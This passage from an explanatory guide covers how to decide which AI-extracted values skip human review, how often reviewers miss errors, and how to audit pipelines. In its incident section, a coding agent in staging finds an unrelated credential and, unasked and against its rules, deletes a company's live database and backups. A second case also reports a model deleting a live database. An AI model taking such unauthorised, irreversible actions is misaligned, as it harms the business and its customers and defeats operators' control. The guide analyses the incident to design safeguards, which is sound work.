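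- whether the text is legible and a separate text-recognition program reads it the same way
- whether the value sits where that field usually appears in documents with a similar layout
- whether it passes the automatic checks and a second model agrees

A small trained program combines the evidence into a probability, and conformal methods set the threshold for a chosen error rate. When the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score. These are the shares of values that it passed:

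| Permitted error rate | Real invoices | Advertising order forms | Synthetic invoices | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.1% | 41.3% | 68.4% | $40 |
| 10% | 49.4% | 70.8% | 72.3% | $20 |
| 20% | 66.5% | 83.8% | 81.6% | $10 |

The last column applies the passing rule, assuming each review costs $2. At an error rate of 5%, skipping review saves money only if an error costs less than $40. If an error costs $500, passing 2,810 of 10,000 invoice values would save $5,620 in reviews but could cause about $70,000 in losses.

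Only about half of the values extracted from the real invoices were right to begin with, so the results are better than they may look. At an error rate of 10%, the models' stated confidence would have passed at most 7% of values, and at most 1.6% on the real invoices. Position on the page was the most useful evidence. Format rules and check digits added little, because most of the wrong values were well formed and few fields had a check digit.

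Other studies show the same trade-off. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), a system that labels radiology reports could automate 90% of them with a match score of 0.86 to 0.87, or 54% to 63% with a score of 0.91 to 0.92. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports a much steeper trade-off for hospital records, where accuracy rose from 64% to 98.6% as the automated share fell from 23% to 0.9%. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports 99.1% accuracy on invoices in the highest confidence band. None of these results would meet a 99.6% threshold, so for now a builder whose errors cost $500 each should expect people to review most values that need reading or interpretation. Values that code copies or looks up are more likely to pass.

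Fewer values pass automatically when the error target must be guaranteed rather than met on average. Gurram's practical method passed 32% of the receipt values with an average error rate of 9.6%, but the rate exceeded the 10% target in almost half of the trials. A version that guaranteed the target with 90% confidence and allowed for clustering by document passed only 6%, and in 19 of 40 trials it passed nothing.

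### How often reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss many errors, especially when a machine has already filled in an answer, so the passing rule's assumption that they catch every error is false. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors didn't fix the errors adequately.

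A wrong suggestion can be worse than none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment probably overstates the effect in ordinary work, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

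Small errors are harder to notice than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI-written scores for teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 55% of the scores that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. A reviewer may likewise notice a tenfold overdose but miss a 20% one. An account number with one wrong digit is probably even harder to spot.

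*One note in three* (2026) cites a company's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes and the company's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The company has an interest in that result, but the gap is large.

#### Putting reviewers' errors into the rule

If reviewers catch only a share c of errors, the rule becomes

p > 1 − R/(c × L)

With c at 44%, the threshold for a $500 error drops from 99.6% to 99.1%. This doesn't make the values any safer. It only means that a review is worth less. For a value that is 98% likely to be right, the average costs are:

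| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Pass without review | $10.00 |
| Perfect review | $2.00 |
| Review that catches 44% of errors | $7.60 |
| The same, if reviewers also spoil 1% of correct values | $12.50 |

In the last case, review does more harm than good. A builder should therefore measure how often reviewers accept wrong values and how often they change right ones. *EduPanel*'s method works for this too. The builder mixes cases with known answers, some showing wrong values, into the normal queue and counts both kinds of mistake. The builder must remove the planted errors before the records move on.

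#### What helps reviewers

Showing the model's uncertainty may help reviewers catch its errors. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of filled prescriptions with reference images. Without AI, they accepted 18.8% of the wrong drugs. When the AI wrongly approved a drug, they accepted it 23.3% of the time if they saw only its verdict and 16.7% if they also saw a chart of its uncertainty. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so these rates represent seven and five acceptances, out of 30 each. The pharmacists also accepted fewer of the drugs the AI rightly approved when they saw the chart, 94.1% compared with 99.2% when they saw only the verdict.

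The pipeline can also hide a doubtful value so that the reviewer starts from a blank field. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on cases where the AI was inaccurate. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% with its predictions and 55% when the system withheld its uncertain ones. But withholding predictions also increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, so the form should label the blank "not determined".

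Reviewers also need to see the source. *Who Fails Where?* recommends linking each value to the text it came from, so that nobody has to reread the whole report. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted, but the paper also warns that highlighting can make people trust wrong answers. For example, a reviewer who sees only the old dose, highlighted, may miss the new one two lines below, so the display should include the surrounding text.

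For checking coordinates, a map should work better than digits, although none of these studies tested one. Few people would notice that 44.318207 had become 44.381207, an error of 7 km, but a dispatcher who expects a campsite by a lake would probably question a pin on a highway. The map should show the uncertainty radius and the place name from the source. For an identifier, the reviewer should see the name it stands for, such as that of the account holder or the hospital.

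Where an error would have serious consequences, the reviewer can enter the value from the source before seeing the model's version, and code can compare the two. This takes longer, but the model's answer can't influence the reviewer's.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The passing rule is impractical when a mistake is permanent and very expensive. If deleting the wrong database costs $500,000 and a review costs $2, the threshold is 99.9996%, and demonstrating that accuracy would take 750,000 error-free cases. Reducing the damage an error can do is much easier.

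#### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database, which was hosted by the company Railway, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

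The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it had a problem with a password or key. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, but the credential also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command containing the volume's ID. The command deleted the live database in nine seconds, along with the backups stored with it.

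The agent probably deleted the volume because it guessed at the scope of the command. The command worked, so the ID was real, and checking that it existed would not have prevented the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the fact that the task was in staging and nobody had asked for a deletion.

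In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the main events and says that Railway later recovered the data. By then, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Crane says that Railway's credentials couldn't be restricted, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating them didn't make the choice clear.

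Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports another case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026 and backups saved only part of the data.

#### Four controls

An agent working in staging should hold a credential scoped to staging. If the agent had held only that credential and could reach no others, the PocketOS command would have failed whatever the agent guessed. Written instructions are no substitute, since the agent's rules already prohibited running destructive commands without being asked.

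The command named its target as a string beginning 3d2c42fb, which would mean nothing to most reviewers. A useful preview would describe the action in words, such as "Delete the live PocketOS database, including its backups". The program should build this text by looking up the ID, because if the agent wrote the description, it would repeat its own mistake. Crane wants confirmation to require a step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. Crane also suggests asking for the volume's name to be typed, which would stop a hurried person but probably not an agent.

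A safeguard such as a delay has to cover every route to an action, particularly the ones that programs use. Railway's website waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now waits too.

If a deletion can be reversed, losing a business's records only interrupts its work, provided somebody notices in time. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed until the customer complains. The pipeline could hold the first transfer to any new account and send the account holder's name to the person who requested the transfer.

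### Finding silent errors after release

Results on test data can be a poor guide to live performance. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites a model that was 97.4% accurate on labelled test data but coded only 41.4% of spending correctly on new data from discount shops. The drop is too large to ignore, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a few popular products can account for much of the spending.

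Errors in values that pass automatically go unnoticed unless someone checks, so the audit must include a random sample of those values. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* suggests checking samples of automatically coded cases as well as the low-confidence ones. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) sorts cases into automatic acceptance, light audit and full review, and experts also checked 20% of the accepted cases. Jin and colleagues point out that banks already have to sample processed documents, which gives them a steady supply of new labels for recalibration.

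Suppose a pipeline passes 10,000 values a day and people audit 100 of them. If the error rate is 0.4%, two days of audits will find three or more errors only about 5% of the time. If an update has raised the rate to 2%, that will happen about 76% of the time. Three errors in two days is therefore a reasonable trigger for stopping automatic passing until someone finds the cause. Rare groups need extra samples, which the builder should give less weight when calculating the overall rate.

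Auditors should work from the source without seeing the model's value, for the same reason as reviewers of high-stakes fields. They should also check the answer key. Three people re-examined 149 values that Gurram's method had passed and found only two wrong (1.3%), although the automatic labels used as the answer key had put the error rate near 10%. Gurram explains that 21% of the values those labels marked as errors were correct. That alone would lower the error rate only from 10% to about 8%, so the bad labels were probably concentrated among the values that passed.

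For each value, the log should keep:

- the input and the supporting passage
- the versions of the model, the prompt and any database used
- the value as the model wrote it and as the pipeline sent it
- the probability, the threshold and the result of each check
- the reviewer's decision and any change
- every system that received the value

For an agent's actions, the log should also record the exact target and the credential used. It should include complaints, rejected claims and returned parcels, each linked to the values that caused them. If an auditor finds that a hospital's ID went out of date in March, one search can list every record that has used it since and every system that needs a correction.
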